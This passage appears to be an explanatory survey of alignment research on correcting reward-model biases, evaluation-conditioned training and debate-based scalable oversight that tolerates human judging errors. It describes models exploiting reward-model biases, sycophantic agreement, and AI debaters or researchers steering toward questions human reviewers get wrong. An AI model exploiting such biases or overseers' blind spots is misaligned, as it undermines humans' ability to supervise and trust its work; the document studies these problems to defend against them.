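Averaging the scores of many answers of about the same length gives an estimate of the bonus for that length. Suppose answers of around 500 characters score 1.0 on average, and answers of around 1,500 characters score 2.5. If a 1,500-character answer scores 3.0 and a 500-character answer scores 2.0, the longer one appears better by 1 point. But length accounts for 1.5 points, so after the correction the shorter answer is ahead by 0.5 points.

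The method needs no new labels or training, and one processor can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, it raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. However, it assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so it can penalise useful detail, as style control can.

### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

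*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers remove one bias from a reward model, the language model may exploit another. This can happen because features of answers tend to occur together. For example, cautious answers are often longer because expressing doubt takes extra words.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and half a point for each unit of confidence, where a unit is one standard deviation among the original language model's answers. Suppose also that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in those answers. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, with β equal to 1 and bell-shaped distributions, training changes average confidence by

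0.5 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.

The reward for length lowers confidence as much as the reward for confidence raises it. If the developer removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by half a unit, even though the reward model is no more biased towards confidence than before.

If length and confidence had been uncorrelated in the original answers, confidence would have risen by half a unit with or without the correction. The effect of a correction therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or makes answers worse, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model and test answers, where only the original language model differs.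 To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to optimise a language model with and without the correction and compare the resulting answers.

The researchers did this with a small Llama model and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four models at each setting. They then tested the models on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, where a model writes its own answer and states how likely that answer is to be right, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

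| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the largest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about where they had been before RLHF, so the penalty caused the change. The models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user challenged it did not change significantly.

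The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Higher confidence added only 4 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the length penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the models refused more questions. They also used only one language model and one reward model, and the 41% accuracy figure has a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%.

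They then retested the correction that Huang and colleagues had proposed, using five reward models and general requests. Across all the answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But RLHF favours some answers over others to the same prompt, and among 64 such answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The two measures can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others, and the correction doesn't separate differences between prompts from differences between answers to the same prompt.

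After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same general request but longer solutions to the same mathematics problem. When the AllenAI model chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the correction reduced its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a component of the reward model's internal activity, did better. On general requests, it weakened the link between score and length for all five reward models. Four of them then chose better answers, but the AllenAI model chose worse ones. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers.

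Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without strengthening another bias. They recommend testing every correction with at least two language models and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. These tests would still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

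### Telling the model who judged the answer

A developer can also leave the biased feedback as it is and describe its source to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a reliable evaluator. The training is meant to teach the model how the preferred answer depends on the evaluator, so that it can work out what a reliable evaluator would want without having seen examples of one's feedback.

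In the first experiment, a Claude model answered political prompts from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers labelled each answer with its viewpoint, trained Llama 3.1 on the labelled answers, and then asked it for unbiased answers to new prompts. Another Claude model judged how evenly Llama treated paired requests from opposite political sides.

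After training with labels, Llama scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after the same training without them. Randomly shuffled labels produced a score of 49.4%, so the improvement depended on accurate labels, not just extra text in the prompt. But Llama scored 82.0% before this training, although it refused requests more often, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted answers. Harris and colleagues also warn that the judge may have favoured the style of a closely related model.

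The second experiment tested whether a model would agree with a user's mistakes. The model was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in this range are equally likely, a model without access to s earns as much on average by accepting wrong answers as by rejecting them. It also earns at least 1 point for accepting a right answer, so it has no reason to check the sum. A model with access to s can learn that rejecting wrong answers earns more when s is below 1.

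At the end, the researchers told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting absent from training. False agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, and accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine runs that varied widely. In six runs, the model responded strongly to the label, but in the other three its original tendency to agree persisted.

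In both experiments, the researchers created the biases themselves, so they could label them accurately. A real developer would first have to find out how each rater errs. The data must also include raters with different biases. If all the raters made the same mistake, every example would have the same description, and the model could not learn from the data how answers should change without that mistake. It would have to rely on what it had already learned about reliable judges.

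### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. One AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. They divide the claim into smaller ones and pursue the points they dispute until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge. Each debate follows only one line of argument, but if both systems argue well, the result should match the one people would reach by judging every question.

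The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects judges' random errors to average out during training, but not their systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that could tolerate some systematic errors even if no one knows in advance where they are. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ.

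Bob may mark questions that make up no more than ε of that distribution, and he can overwrite the human answer whenever the debate reaches one of them. If people's mistakes support a false claim, Bob can mark the questions they got wrong and correct the answers. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that would survive any changes within that limit. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

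For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 100 smaller questions have the answer "yes", and Bob can overwrite ten of the answers. If people answer "yes" to 70, Bob can reduce that to 60, and Alice still wins. If they answer "yes" to 55, Bob can reduce that to 45, and Alice loses even if all 55 answers were right. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones that have only narrow support.

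The protection also depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates towards such questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers could measure ε over the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe. But they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those questions, even though a debater can gain by finding questions that people get wrong.

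In practice, Bob can't list every possible question in advance. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to mark each question that comes up. Resetting Cliff before each question keeps the decisions consistent, and developers can test Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But Cliff might need to anticipate much of the debate to choose well, and Irving has no solution to this.

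### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answers.

Irving offered two partial solutions to the problem of choosing ε. The first is to compare ordinary judgments with those of teams that have more expertise and time, on questions where such teams can give more accurate answers. This would give some idea of ε, but it reveals only the mistakes that extra effort removes, so it will underestimate ε if the experts make some of the same mistakes as ordinary raters. The second is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It shows how much error a useful debate can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that.

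Dai also objected that a small fraction of all questions could include every question relevant to a particular debate. As an analogy, Dai replaced the human judge with an oracle that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and made the debate about one program. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of those about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the result without the oracle.

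Dai was unsure how well the analogy applies to human judges, and Irving's reply did not address this. But a debate about a rare disease could have the same problem. If questions about the disease make up 0.1% of all questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite all of them. Measuring ε only over questions about that disease would prevent this, but it requires the stronger assumption that people are right about nearly all of those questions.

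Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a much richer theory of human error that would account for causes such as fatigue, haste and flattery, which a single fraction ε leaves out.

Irving has also pointed out that systematic bias can make even the full examination unsafe, without any of the shortcuts used in debate. One example is people's optimism about new safety schemes, which matters if developers ask AI systems to invent such schemes and people to judge them. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether a newer form of debate could let one side block questions that exploit human bias.

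### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) later developed the idea of an argument that can tolerate errors. It calls a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers it uses would not change its result. The fraction is taken only over the answers used in that computation, so Bob could not use the allowed errors to cover every relevant question, as he could in Dai's example.

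Robustness makes it possible to check the work of a single AI system without an opponent. The system reports its result along with the human answers that support it. If the result differs from what people's real answers would produce, more than a fraction ε of the reported answers must be false, so checking a random sample is likely to find one. If ε is 1%, for example, 300 checks will miss all the false answers less than 5% of the time.

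*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the amount of checking needed by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In tests with an image classifier in place of human judges, the method typically needed about 76 checks, even for a computation that would otherwise have used the classifier 67 million times.

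These checks compare the system's report with what people would say, and people may be wrong. A robust computation still gives the right result if people answer no more than a fraction ε of its questions wrongly, but a shared misconception about its subject could make them wrong on many more. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote, though voting would not correct a shared misconception.

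In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let one debater, Bob, win by showing that the other's argument depends too much on individual answers. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose the other debater, Alice, says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking a paper at random from her two-thirds. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, Alice loses because her argument is so fragile.

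Debate saves more work when each paper's soundness depends on further claims. With three levels of 99 claims each, a full examination would take about 970,000 questions. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, he needs about 64 debates on average to expose the lie.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. Any large improvement would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, and knowing the pattern of their mistakes might help.
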